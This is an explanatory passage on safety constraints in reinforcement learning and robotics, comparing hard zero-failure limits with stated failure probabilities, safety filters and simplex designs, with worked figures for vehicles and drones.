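Miller, Zeitler and their colleagues require that the system never fail, however much this reduces its reward. Reinforcement learning methods often limit average violations instead, but Zeitler and colleagues object that it is hard to find a limit low enough to guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state. In their tests, a method of this kind met both requirements in 100%, 0% and 12% of episodes. It had only about a quarter as much training as the other methods, which may partly explain the low figures.

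Oh and colleagues dispute the common perception that safety filtering sacrifices performance, based on their proof about training behind a perfect filter. But the two sides disagree about return that is available only by accepting some risk, and the proof doesn't cover that.

Later simplex designs try to reduce the performance lost to hard limits by certifying more states as safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* does the computationally intensive analysis before deployment and assembles the safe region for current conditions while the robot drives. A decision takes 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst.

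People who accept a stated failure probability argue that zero risk is often impossible. If wind has no upper limit, every flight carries some risk, so a drone that must never leave its airspace can never take off. A filter that blocks every hazard in its training data can also miss hazards in new data. Mootz and colleagues built such a filter on the safety latent by blocking every group of similar actions that contained a recorded hazard. In new data, it blocked 42–44% of safe actions and let through 1.1–1.3% of hazards. The filter calibrated to a 1% miss rate blocked only 20.5% of safe actions.

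In practice, requiring zero failure also involves a probability. The proof assumes a largest gust, a longest delay or a weakest brake, and someone has to decide how unlikely worse conditions must be. The disagreement matters most for risks inside the model. A hard limit requires the designer to remove all of them, while a failure budget lets the designer keep some for higher return.

The hard limit, with a stated probability for whatever the model leaves out, is easier to defend when failures could harm people and a usable safe region exists. A price per failure suits damage the operator pays for, such as a dented bumper or a lost parcel. In the buffer example, a hard limit would rule out all five settings, so the engineers would need a slower vehicle or a better sensor before choosing a margin.

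A stated probability also needs a unit, such as per hazardous action or per day. If a vehicle's task policy proposes 50 hazardous actions a day and the filter accepts 0.2% of them, it accepts one about every ten days. Across a fleet of ten such vehicles, the filters would accept about one a day.
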